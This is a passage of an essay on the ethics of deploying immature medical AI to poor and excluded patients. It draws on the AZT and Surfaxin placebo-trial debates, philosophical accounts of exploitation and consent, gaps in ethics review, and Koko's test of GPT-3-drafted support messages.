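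Suppose 30,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned people want to use such an app. It would find 60 melanomas early in the larger group but falsely reassure 5 people in the smaller one. Releasing it to everyone would help 60 people and harm 5, while delaying it would help nobody and harm nobody. Releasing it only to light-skinned people would help 60 and harm nobody, so on these numbers it is the best option. The gap between the groups would grow, but only because one group gains. Someone who objects has to think either that avoiding the wider gap justifies 60 late diagnoses, or that the exclusion itself wrongs the people left out.

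Excluding patients with dark skin is easier to accept if the missing data couldn't have existed. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that injustice may be part of why there are so few pictures of dark skin, and that a company as rich as Google could presumably have paid for more. They worry that selective deployment would reward companies for building a version for the majority and vaguely promising one for everyone else. So they want regulators to demand a scientific reason for the exclusion and a timely plan to end it. They would also require developers to tell the excluded patients why the AI isn't for them, and health services to give those patients easier access to human specialists.

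That last condition usually fails for people with few alternatives. A dark-skinned patient in London whom the app excludes can still see a dermatologist, but many people in encampments will see nobody if Akido leaves them out. Vandersluis and Savulescu's reasoning therefore favours including people in encampments, since they say that an AI which is less accurate for a group but still benefits it overall should be available to that group, along with honest figures about its accuracy. Their policy protects people who have other options. They also limit their claims to rare conditions and warn against extending those claims too readily.

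Selective deployment also requires knowing for whom the AI works. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers older, rule-based tools that sort patients by urgency. They sorted between 81% and 97.6% of patients safely, but no study checked whether they were equally safe for different groups, even when the researchers had the data to do so. Groups are also hard to separate in practice. The Cambridge tool might also work poorly for trans women or very young women, and a chatbot often has no information about whether its user has a home.

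Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that excluded groups could be "fast followers", who get the AI after others have put up with its early faults. This is attractive, but these groups may wait a long time. Amirfar recalls that hospitals for poor patients were often the last to benefit from earlier technologies. Going second also gives incomplete protection. Insured patients might use ScopeAI for five years without anyone learning that it doesn't ask about showers, and the first homeless patients to use it would then still be the first affected by that fault.

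But many errors are not specific to the street. If the system confuses bronchitis with heart failure, that error would show up in any clinic, where patients can phone a doctor when the inhaler doesn't work. A developer that wanted to be fair could look for those errors there first. It could then start with a small number of people in the encampments who have no doctor, and send a worker back to each of them after three days. For the first year, a street doctor might then care for 230 patients instead of 350. The other 120 would have to wait, which would harm some of them, so the slower start would be justified only while it was still uncovering serious mistakes.

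## When a deal that helps both sides is still exploitation

A company that refused to pay for return visits to homeless patients, or kept all the profit from what it learned by treating them, could say that the patients were still better off than with no doctor at all. Medical researchers had this argument in the 1990s, when critics attacked a series of drug trials in poor countries even though participants seemed no worse off for taking part.

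### Short-course AZT and the placebo

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that AZT could cut the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby by about two thirds. The women took it five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy, and received it by drip during labour. Their newborns took it for six weeks. This regimen became standard care in the United States, but it cost about $800, and many women in poor countries did not see a doctor early enough to start it.

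Researchers wanted to know whether a shorter, cheaper course would work. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* describes a trial of 397 pregnant women with HIV, which Thai and American researchers began at two Bangkok hospitals in 1996. Half the women took AZT tablets twice a day from the 36th week and every three hours during labour, and the others took a placebo. All of them received infant formula, because breastfeeding can pass on the virus. The estimated risk of infection was 9.2% for babies in the AZT group and 18.6% in the placebo group. The short course cost about $50.

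When the researchers published these results, 17 babies in the AZT group and 35 in the placebo group had tested positive for HIV. If the placebo group had received the long course, and it had worked as well in Bangkok as in the United States and France, about 12 babies in that group might have tested positive.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen had condemned such trials in 1997. The critics argued that researchers from a country that uses an effective treatment may not withhold it from anyone in a study, according to the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in International Research*. Otherwise, they argued, babies would catch HIV and die unnecessarily. They wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one instead. Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, thought the justifications resembled those for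 the Tuskegee study, where researchers also argued that the patients would have gone untreated anyway.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They thought the Tuskegee comparison was unfair because the Tuskegee researchers had deprived men of an available treatment. Nobody had shown that the long course worked in poor countries, which couldn't afford it anyway. Comparing the short course with a placebo would show definitively whether it worked. Varmus and Satcher agreed with their critics that it would be wrong to test drugs on poor people for use only in rich countries.

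Other defenders pointed out that a placebo trial needs fewer participants and finishes sooner, which matters a great deal if a government acts on the results. About 20,000 women with HIV gave birth in Thailand each year. If all of them had taken the short course, about 1,900 fewer babies a year would have caught the virus. A long delay in getting results could therefore have led to many more infections than occurred in the placebo group.

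The placebo group also prevented a possible mistake. Of the women on placebo, 18.6% infected their babies, compared with 24.2% of untreated women at the same hospitals a few years earlier. If the researchers had used the older figure as the baseline, a useless drug would have seemed to prevent nearly a quarter of infections.

Another trial in Thailand later supported the critics. All 1,437 women in it received AZT, for varying lengths of time. Public Citizen's *Statement Concerning an Ethical NEJM Study* (2000) reports that 10.5% of babies caught HIV when both mother and baby had a short course, and 6.5% when both had a long one. Public Citizen argued that 10.5% was so far below the rate in any untreated group that nobody had needed a placebo. That argument is easier to make because the drug worked well. If the short course had prevented only a fifth of infections, researchers would have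 struggled to tell it apart from no treatment without a placebo group.

### The plan to test Surfaxin

The case for a placebo was much weaker in a trial that the American company Discovery Laboratories planned in 2001. Premature babies often develop respiratory distress syndrome because their lungs lack surfactant, a substance that helps the air sacs stay open. Four surfactant drugs were already on the US market, and such drugs cut newborn deaths by about a third. The company wanted to test a fifth, Surfaxin, on 650 babies in Latin America, mainly in Bolivia, according to *The Surfaxin Trial and The Ethics of Exploitation in Global Clinical Research*. Half would get a placebo, whereas in Europe the company planned to give every baby either Surfaxin or an approved drug.

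Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug* estimated that 17 of the 325 babies on placebo would die preventable deaths. It assumed that 30% of premature babies in these countries died within a month, that half of those deaths were due to the syndrome, and that a surfactant would prevent 34% of them (325 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.34). According to Public Citizen's *Description of Efforts to Redesign Surfactant (Surfaxin) Study in Latin America* (2007), the company reasoned that babies in those countries did not receive surfactant anyway. This was true of the hospitals it had in mind.

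If Surfaxin worked as well as the existing drugs, the same assumptions give these results for all 650 babies:

| | Preventable deaths |
|---|---|
| No trial | 33 |
| Trial with a placebo group | 17 |
| Trial in which the comparison group gets an approved drug | 0 |

So the company's plan would have saved about 17 babies and harmed none. Even the babies on placebo might have benefited, because the company offered to train the hospitals' staff. But the company could have saved about 17 more by buying an approved drug for the comparison group. At list prices of $1,079 to $2,440 per baby, that would have cost between $350,000 and $800,000.

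The two trials also differed in who was likely to benefit. Thailand's health ministry helped run the AZT trial because it wanted a treatment that Thailand could afford. Surfaxin would have been the fifth drug of its kind in the United States, and at the prices such drugs sold for, most buyers would have been in rich countries. But the company offered the drug to hospitals in the trial at a discount, and later promised to sell it very cheaply for ten years throughout the participating countries. In April 2001, after a campaign against the use of a placebo, the company redesigned the study so that every baby would get active treatment, according to Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001).

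### Which standard of care is owed

Measured against the factual baseline, meaning what would have happened without the trial, neither placebo group lost anything. The critics were using a moral baseline, which is what patients are owed whether or not they now receive it. People have given at least four answers to what patients in a trial are owed:

1. The best treatment proven anywhere. Lurie and Wolfe took this view, and the Declaration of Helsinki seemed to support them. It promised every patient in a study "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method".
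2. The treatment that people in the area now get. Researchers, mostly American, tried to add the words "that would otherwise be available to him or her" to the declaration. After international protests, the World Medical Association rejected that draft.
3. The best treatment available in the country's public health system. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, proposed this in 2002 as a minimum where a worldwide standard would be inappropriate.
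4. The treatment that experts have shown to work in local conditions, whether or not anyone there gets it. The philosopher Alex John London put forward this standard in 2000.

London's standard best explains why many people find the Surfaxin plan worse than the AZT trials. Nobody had tested the long AZT course on women who came to a clinic late in pregnancy. But surfactants work in any hospital that can ventilate a premature baby, and the Surfaxin trial required such hospitals. London's standard can also reward neglect, because if nobody studies a treatment in poor countries, researchers can keep saying that nobody has shown it works there.

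A worldwide standard avoids this, but can make it hard to study cheaper treatments. In the second Thai trial, the researchers stopped the shortest course early because too many babies caught HIV. That was right for the women in the trial, but a country that could afford nothing better would still have wanted to know how well the $50 course worked.

The current Declaration of Helsinki lets researchers give less than the best proven treatment only if they have compelling scientific reasons and the patients face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The declaration would rule out both placebo groups, because HIV infection and the death of a newborn are irreversible.

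These rules apply differently to AI, because most immature AI has no proven version that anyone could withhold. If a lottery decides which African clinics get an AI adviser first, the clinics that wait aren't missing a proven treatment. It would be harder to justify leaving chest X-rays unread in the comparison group of a tuberculosis study, or sending patients home without drugs the company could easily supply.

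### What makes a deal exploitative

Even when patients get the standard of care, a company can take too much from them in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The wrong in slavery and fraud is obvious because they leave their victims worse off. Alan Wertheimer, an American philosopher whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, was more interested in deals that both sides consent to and gain from.

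In a typical example, a man sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. She is much better off than if he had walked past, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

A fair price is hard to define. Wertheimer proposed the price in an imaginary competitive market, where neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. With several sellers in the desert, water would cost a few dollars. An equal split of the gains doesn't work as a standard, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains from the sale and would count as exploiting the man with the water.

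In the Surfaxin case, the company's plan for Europe gives a rough idea of the terms a competitive market would produce. European parents could turn to other hospitals and approved drugs, so the company offered every baby an active treatment. It offered less to Bolivian parents, who had neither alternative.

But a defender of the company could ask why Bolivia should get European terms. John Locke wrote in 1661 that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town near famine than in one with plenty, as long as he charges the going rate there. But he may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. In some ways, a country without surfactant is more like the hungry town than the ship. Wertheimer conceded that a price could be non-exploitative without being just. His account therefore supports a strong objection to a company that takes advantage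 of one desperate clinic, but a weaker objection to one that pays the going rate in a desperate country.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder instead focus on need. In their view, someone who profits from dealing with a person whose basic needs are unmet exploits that person unless they make sure those needs are met. This fits the Surfaxin case, but it is unclear how much the one who profits owes. Someone who buys an apple from a poor woman's stall can't owe her a year's living expenses, and a company that screens patients for eye disease presumably doesn't owe them housing.

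Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is a form of domination in which people enrich themselves by using their power over others, and that it is wrong even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller has some power over a hungry customer, but does nothing wrong by selling her lunch at an ordinary price.

Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation occurs when, because of an earlier injustice, one person gains more from a deal and the other gains less than they otherwise would have. Matt Zwolinski replies that you can exploit a hiker who got lost through her own bad planning. But a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

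Benjamin Ferguson adds that people exploit someone only if they gain unfairly and believe, or should have believed, that their gain wrongs the other person. This would excuse a company that makes an honest mistake about a fair price, but not for long if it knows what it pays for the same thing elsewhere.

The same deal can be wrong under all of these accounts, but they suggest different remedies. If the price is too low, the remedy is to raise it, whereas patients who are dominated need another clinic they could use instead. If the problem is an old injustice, the company may owe less than the government that caused it.

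### The non-worseness claim

Defenders of these deals have a powerful reply. If a company could have stayed at home and helped nobody, how can it be worse to help people a bit and make money from it? Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. Applied to a company that is considering a trial in a poor country, the argument goes:

1. The company has a right to stay away.
2. The company and the patients are both better off with the deal than without it.
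3. Both sides validly consent.
4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets these conditions cannot be morally worse than no deal.
6. Anything that is no worse than a permissible option is also permissible.

So the deal is permissible. Berkey notes in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* that some philosophers limit this claim to voluntary deals, and others also require that the deal harm no third parties. That last condition would fail, and premise 4 would be false, if an AI service caused a clinic to close and so harmed the clinic's other patients.

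The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers who work on exploitation doubt the claim. They disagree about where it goes wrong.

Malmqvist (2016), in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect*, rejects premise 5. He argues that when companies move trials to poor countries, exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them if the deal takes advantage of unjust conditions. Such a company is complicit in the injustice, unlike one that stays away. This is plausible for Surfaxin, since the plan depended on hospitals having no surfactant. But Malmqvist has to explain why the builder who rebuilds the burned house isn't complicit too. The best answer is probably that the builder would have charged the same without the arson, while the company's terms depended on the hospitals' poverty.

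Adam Bailey rejects premise 6. He argues that an act can benefit people more than a permissible alternative would and still be wrong. For example, a doctor who is free to spend her weekend at home might instead go to a village that has no doctor and treat only patients of her own religion. Some villagers would be better off than if she had stayed home and none would be worse off, but she would still have done something wrong.

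In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz argues that a puzzle about exploitation has the same solution as one about charity. It seems permissible to give nothing to charity, but wrong to give $1,000 to a charity that would save one person when an equally convenient one would save ten, even though saving one is better than saving nobody. A natural explanation is that the cost of giving excuses a person from donating, but not from choosing the worse charity, because the better one costs no more.

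If this explanation is right, a company can cite the cost of a trial to defend staying away, but not to defend unfair terms when fair ones would cost little extra. It has a better excuse when fair terms are expensive. Several hundred thousand dollars for surfactant might have been a serious expense for a small company, though perhaps not compared with the cost of a whole trial.

You could also reject premise 1, that the company is permitted to stay away. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, explains why this is uncomfortable. If exploiting people is wrong even when they consent and would suffer otherwise, it seems to follow that we should leave them to suffer. To avoid this conclusion, we apparently have to accept very demanding duties to help vulnerable people, under which every drug company that runs no trials in Bolivia would be doing something wrong.

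Premise 1 is much less plausible for a government. A state that owes its citizens health care may not simply do nothing, so it can't use the non-worseness claim to defend a poor AI service. The claim is most useful to private companies and charities that have no prior duty to the patients.

Ferguson has since questioned whether the critics can explain why such deals are wrong. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, he rejects the common view that their unfairness makes them wrong. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. If consent can also make unfair terms permissible, many of these deals do not wrong anyone. A defender of the company would then need premise 3 to be true, but it is doubtful that a mother's consent is valid if refusing means her baby gets no treatment.

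The critics seem right that unfair terms can wrong people who gain from them. The doctor in the village is a clear case, and most of us would resent the man who charged $1,000 for water even as we paid him. But the non-worseness claim shows that such a wrong is unusual in that the exploited person has a complaint about the terms but usually doesn't want the deal cancelled.

### If critics drive the company away

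The patients want the deal, so condemning it could hurt them. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing exploitation can leave a vulnerable person with "an even worse fate than being exploited". Faraci's article about sweatshops, *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019), raises the possibility that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing in order to do more good.

The critics of the Surfaxin trial risked driving the company to cancel it. If nobody had objected, 17 babies would have died preventable deaths. If the company had accepted the critics' demand, none would have, but if it had cancelled the trial, 33 would have. So for the babies in the trial, the campaign was worth the risk as long as the company was more likely than not to stay. The company did stay, or at least redesigned the trial.

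Whether a company stays depends partly on its alternatives. Wertheimer thought that a ban on exorbitant prices could be effective against a monopolist, who could charge less and still profit, but a seller in a highly competitive market may be unable to offer better terms. Many AI companies are probably closer to the monopolist, since they have something a clinic can't easily get elsewhere and can afford to give up some of the gain. But they also have many poor countries to choose from. If Rwanda asks for a share of the profits and its neighbours don't, the company can move to one of them.

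Countries have good reason to agree on minimum terms together, so that a company can't escape them by crossing a border. This is one purpose of international codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki. A health ministry can also make its patients harder to exploit by giving them an alternative, since a clinic with a nurse and a stock of basic drugs can turn down a bad offer.

### The charge that AI companies test unfinished systems abroad

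*Decolonial AI*, a 2020 paper by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, argues that technology companies beta-test unfinished systems on people in poor countries, where legal protections are weaker. It links this to "ethics dumping", which means moving research to places that allow what the home country would forbid. Its main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The paper says the firm tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them in the United States and Britain.

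The example only partly fits the charge. The Kenyan election came after the American campaign that made the company notorious, so it can't have been a trial run for that campaign. Kenyan and Nigerian voters also gained nothing from the arrangement, which makes it a much simpler wrong than offering imperfect care to a patient who would otherwise have none.

Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offered something closer to a deal that benefits both sides. In 2022 Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review that it had scanned the eyes of nearly half a million people, many of them in poor countries, in exchange for cryptocurrency or other small rewards. Worldcoin used the scans to improve its recognition software. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

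Similar incentives exist in medicine. The Hastings Center's *Research in Resource-Poor Countries* notes that research sponsors are drawn to these countries by larger numbers of subjects and fewer financial and regulatory constraints. But sponsors also go because the diseases are there, and the briefing adds that the world still spends too little on these countries' health problems. In eye care, nearly half of the research papers on AI come from China and the United States. Neglect may therefore be a more common failing than exploitation, at least in medicine, as Gates's argument would lead you to expect.

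Both complaints may have the same cause, since a company loses equally little by ignoring people with little money or power as by using them. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises philosophers who define exploitation by looking only at the single transaction. Mohamed, Png and Isaac likewise object mainly to a pattern, in which some countries supply the data and others own the products. Showing that one clinic got a reasonable deal doesn't refute that objection.

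### When a company learns from poor patients and sells elsewhere

Suppose a company offers a free AI triage service to 10,000 patients at poor clinics. The service is worth $3 to each patient, after allowing for its mistakes, and costs the company $2 per patient. The company also records what the AI advised at each visit and what happened next. Each record is worth $20 to the company, which can use it to improve a product for rich countries. The company gains $18 per patient, and each patient gains $3.

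The unequal shares don't prove exploitation, as the desert hiker example showed. A better test is to compare the price with what the company pays for such records where patients and hospitals can refuse. If hospitals in Boston charge $12 for an equally useful record, $12 is a reasonable guess at a fair price. The company would still gain $6 per patient, and the clinics would get $120,000, which would pay quite a few nurses in many poor countries. A lower price could be fair if the clinics' records were less complete, but not merely because the clinics had no other offers.

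The four accounts of exploitation raise different problems with the original deal:

| Account | What would make the deal exploitative | What might put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Fair market price | The company pays clinics nothing for records that it buys elsewhere | Comparable payment, in money or services |
| Need | The AI finds sick patients, and the company profits while they go untreated | Paying for treatment or referral |
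| Domination | Patients at the only clinic must hand over their data to be seen | Care for those who refuse |
| Past injustice | The low price depends on a shortage that earlier injustice created | A price that ignores the shortage, and redress from those who caused it |

Selling the mature product elsewhere isn't wrong in itself. Patients in Boston can use an improved AI without taking anything from patients in Kigali, and their payments may keep the free service running. It becomes a problem when the first clinics get no share of those gains, or when the company fixes only the errors that rich customers care about.

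A company might answer that the free care is payment for the records. That is a fair answer if the two are worth roughly the same, but in this example the care is worth $3. For many early services, there is also no reliable estimate of their value to patients, while the company usually has some idea of what its data are worth. A clinic that accepts an unproven service in exchange for valuable records takes most of the risk.

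### Reasonable availability or fair benefits

Research ethicists have two rival rules for what a poor community should get in return for hosting research. The older one is reasonable availability. CIOMS said in the 1990s that a sponsor should ensure that any successful product is "made reasonably available" to the community where the research took place. A company that tests a drug in Bolivia and sells it only in the United States would break this rule.

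In 2001 a group of researchers and ethicists, many of them from African countries, met in Malawi and proposed replacing reasonable availability with a rule called fair benefits. They pointed out that most trials don't produce a successful product, so reasonable availability often gives the community nothing. A community might also prefer something else, such as a clinic, trained staff or a share of the profits. Under their rule, the community decides whether the whole package is fair, and the terms are made public so that other communities can compare them.

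The fair benefits standard is more flexible, but it relies on bargaining power that poor communities lack. A desperate clinic may accept very little and call it fair. Publishing the terms helps only if other companies have offered better ones. The reasonable availability standard is cruder, but a company can't bargain it away.

London examines a related requirement, that research should respond to the health needs of the people who host it. CIOMS asks for this too, but London notes that people interpret the requirement's terms in conflicting ways. A company could claim that almost any medical AI responds to a need in a country with few doctors. A narrower reading would require the company to study a problem that local patients have, in their language and with the tests and drugs their clinics stock.

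AZT shows how hard it can be to achieve reasonable availability with a physical product. The short course was far cheaper than the long one, but still cost about eight times what most developing countries spent on health care per patient each year, according to Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*. The group wanted the manufacturer to cut the price sharply or give the drug away. Without such a step, a successful trial would have helped few of the women it was meant to help.

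Software is different because another copy costs little. At Penda, the model cost 4 cents per patient. A company that has improved an AI with the help of poor patients can usually offer the better version to those patients' clinics at close to cost, so the excuse that fair terms are too expensive is rather weak. Google partly did this with the eye-screening system that first struggled in Thailand. In 2024 it licensed the system to partners there and in India, who planned about six million free screenings over ten years.

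But a cheap copy isn't enough if the product no longer suits the clinics. A company could keep its promise and still supply a version built around American drugs and laboratory tests, or leave the clinics with an old model while everyone else got newer ones. So a reasonable contract would specify languages, local testing and updates as well as the price.

A fair deal would also need something from the fair benefits approach, because many AI pilots will fail. Patients who put up with a bad product still help the company learn, perhaps more than those who use a good one. Clinics whose only reward is access to the finished AI get nothing if the company abandons it. Paying them for their records, or for a nurse's time during the pilot, compensates them whether or not the AI works.

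## Consent, and when a launch is an experiment

Even if a company pays a clinic fairly for its records, the clinic's patients may not have freely agreed to use the AI. Companies that serve people with few alternatives can often truthfully say that nobody has to use their product. Critics answer that people who would otherwise get no care have little choice. They also accuse the companies of experimenting on people, which in a hospital or university would normally require informed consent and an ethics review.

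### Threats, tempting offers and poor options

People use the word "coercion" loosely for almost any pressure to accept something. At least three different things go under that name:

1. Coercion proper, which means getting someone to agree by threatening her. A shelter coerces a resident if its staff say she will lose her bed unless she lets an AI diagnose her.
2. Undue inducement, which means offering something so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment of the risk. Suppose a company pays a man with chest pains $500 to consult its AI instead of going to hospital, and the money stops him from thinking about his heart.
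3. Choice from poor options, which involves neither a threat nor a distorting reward. A farmer consults an AI because the nearest doctor is three hours away.

The shelter should withdraw its threat, and the company should withdraw its payment. But taking the AI away from the farmer would not make his choice any freer, because he would still need a doctor closer to home.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends partly on what the person is owed. On Wertheimer's account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she is entitled to be. A charity that tells the farmer "our AI or nothing" is making him an offer, because it owes him no care. A public health system that owes him a doctor and says the same thing is threatening to withhold care he is entitled to. The problem is worse in services that people must use, such as a welfare office.

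### Can people consent if the alternative is nothing?

The argument that such consent is void goes roughly like this:

1. Consent is valid only if a person gives it voluntarily.
2. A choice is not voluntary if she makes it only because she has no acceptable alternative.
3. Many first users accept immature AI only because they would otherwise go without.
4. It is wrong to give someone a risky service without her valid consent.

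So it is wrong to give these people immature AI. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has defended a view of voluntariness much like premise 2. This view has some appeal, since few people would say that a starving man freely agrees to work all day for a piece of bread.

The argument would also forbid a good deal of ordinary medicine. A woman with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, but her surgeon may operate if she agrees. You could say that her choice is involuntary but her consent is still valid, which rejects premise 1, or that her choice is voluntary, which rejects premise 2. Either way, a lack of alternatives is not enough to void consent. When consent is void, the reason is usually something the other side did, such as threatening or lying, and the surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis. This defence works well for a charity that arrives in a district without doctors,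 but less well for a hospital chain that closed the local clinic and now offers its former patients a chatbot.

If the farmer's problem is having too few options, banning the AI seems to make it worse, as long as the AI is better for him than going without and doesn't displace other care, such as a visiting nurse. But some options are worth removing because they drive out better ones. For example, if patients can sign away any right to see a human, a company has little reason to employ one.

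Poor options alone don't justify banning early AI, but they are a good reason to regulate the terms on which companies offer it.

### What consent can and cannot do

Asking people with few alternatives for consent still protects them, provided they get honest information, can refuse, and have another option if they do.

A company can't disclose an error rate that it doesn't yet know, but it can tell people that an AI is involved, that nobody has yet shown it to work for patients like them, what the company will do with their records, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Many companies do much less. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* found some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. One is called OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, but its privacy policy states that it provides no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment, so a user who has read only the name doesn't know what she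 has agreed to.

Refusal must also carry no penalty, so a patient who declines the AI should keep her shelter bed and her place in the queue. This protects her little if the AI is the only care available, which makes access to a human very important. Even slow access helps, because she can use the AI for a rash and wait for a doctor about a lump.

Consent cannot make unfair terms fair, and Ferguson's suggestion that it might at least make them permissible is doubtful. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to cut her open. If he then charges ten times the usual fee because no other surgeon is within reach, she can still object to the fee even though she agreed to the operation. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a passenger who agrees to ride in a driverless taxi does not consent on behalf of the pedestrians around it.

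### Why most launches escape ethics review

Before a study begins at a hospital or university, a committee usually checks its risks and consent forms. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Whether an IRB reviews a new AI service depends mainly on what the developers intend and who funds it, and much less on how risky the service is.

Like the Belmont Report, federal rules define research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. They also apply mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, though the Food and Drug Administration has its own requirements for trials of drugs and medical devices. This leaves several ways to try something new on people without a review:

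- A product launch escapes because the company's stated purpose is to serve customers. It may learn a great deal from them, but it pays for the launch itself and keeps what it learns.
- A quality-improvement project escapes because a hospital is trying to improve its own service, not to discover something for everyone else.
- A regulatory sandbox, such as Utah's, usually escapes because it tries out a product under a waiver. Officials do supervise it, but they mainly ask whether the state can safely relax a rule. An ethics committee would also ask whether the right people are bearing the risk.

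These exemptions have a decent rationale, since clinics would improve very slowly if a committee had to approve every new form and software update. But they suit small changes with familiar risks, and an AI that takes over diagnosis is not such a change. The Belmont Report's definition of practice also requires a reasonable expectation of success, which is hard to claim for immature AI. A launch without a protocol doesn't count as research either, so some of the riskiest products fit neither category.

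### Koko's GPT-3 messages

Koko is a nonprofit that connects people in distress with volunteers who write them short messages of support. On the chat platform Discord, a bot asks the person a few questions, such as "What's the darkest thought you have about this?", and passes the problem on anonymously to another user. In October 2022, Koko let these volunteers use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft their replies. Volunteers could send, edit or reject each draft. Koko ended the test after a few days, by which time about 4,000 people had received some 30,000 messages written this way.

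Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He wrote that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times fell by half, but that the approach failed once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan called Koko's conduct a good way to set back the use of AI in mental health.

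In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said he had been misunderstood, and that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team. He said Koko had told users about the AI when they joined, and that each message carried a note saying the volunteer had written it with Koko Bot. But *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* quotes the welcome text on Koko's server, which promised "real people who truly get you". A lonely teenager who had read that might not have taken much notice of a note about a bot. Even if she did, the note would only let her ignore the message, and she would still have no reply written entirely by a person.

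Morris said the test "would be exempt" from the consent requirements because he did not plan to publish it. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that he also pointed out that participants had opted in and were anonymous. Gizmodo concluded that Koko neither needed nor received IRB approval.

That may be the correct reading of the rules, but it makes them odd, because the risk to a suicidal user is the same whether or not Koko writes a paper afterwards. If anything, a plan to publish makes the risk easier to justify, since other services can then learn from the result. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that companies in digital mental health often leave failed experiments unpublished.

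Koko's launch was also weak as an experiment. Volunteers decided when to use the AI, so they may have used it for easier problems, or those who used it more may already have been better at the job. And people's ratings of a message don't show whether they felt better the next day. A properly designed trial would have looked more like an experiment on vulnerable people, but Koko would have learned much more about whether the AI helped them.

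### The rules on AI therapy since then

When Koko ran its test, the United States had hardly any rules on AI therapy. *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that Illinois, Nevada and Utah acted first, in 2025. By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed bans in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

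Counts of state chatbot laws vary with what people include. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for an app maker, found six states with laws aimed at such chatbots. That count includes Utah but not Colorado or Maine, and leaves out any law Moen could not read in an official text. Moen also found twelve laws, in eleven states, that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help.

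California has been more hesitant. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for AI in formal health care (Ibarra, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). The governor vetoed it but signed another bill, AB 1979, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

A ban on advertising chatbots as therapists would have made little difference to Koko, which told users that its helpers were neither therapists nor counsellors. A rule requiring Koko to disclose its use of AI would have been more useful. But a company can comply with advertising bans, disclosure rules and crisis-referral requirements without finding out whether its service works.

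The bans also take an option away from people who have few. In a poll cited by KFF Health News, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to report using AI tools, and nearly 60% of adults who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. If they lose their therapy app, many will probably turn to a general chatbot not sold as therapy. Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said OpenAI engineers had told him that 5 to 10% of ChatGPT's then roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support. That is 40 to 80 million people, far more than any therapy app serves.

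### Objecting to the experiment but not the policy

Koko attracted criticism largely because Morris described what he had done as a comparison and published the numbers. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this reaction is common. It reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, most of them members of the American public.

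In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections from catheters. Some read that he has safety precautions printed on the back of every doctor's badge, and others that he puts them on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to the badge or the poster to find out which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), people rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

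No patient in the experiment gets anything that people thought inappropriate, so the low score is puzzling. Consent doesn't obviously explain it either, because the director doesn't ask for consent in any of the three stories. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's written reasons, 18% of those who read about a randomized test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone. About 24% of the randomized-test readers objected to treating people as "guinea pigs" or otherwise experimenting on them, compared with one person out of 791 in the policy groups. Doctors and other staff at Geisinger, a large American health system, reacted much as the public did.

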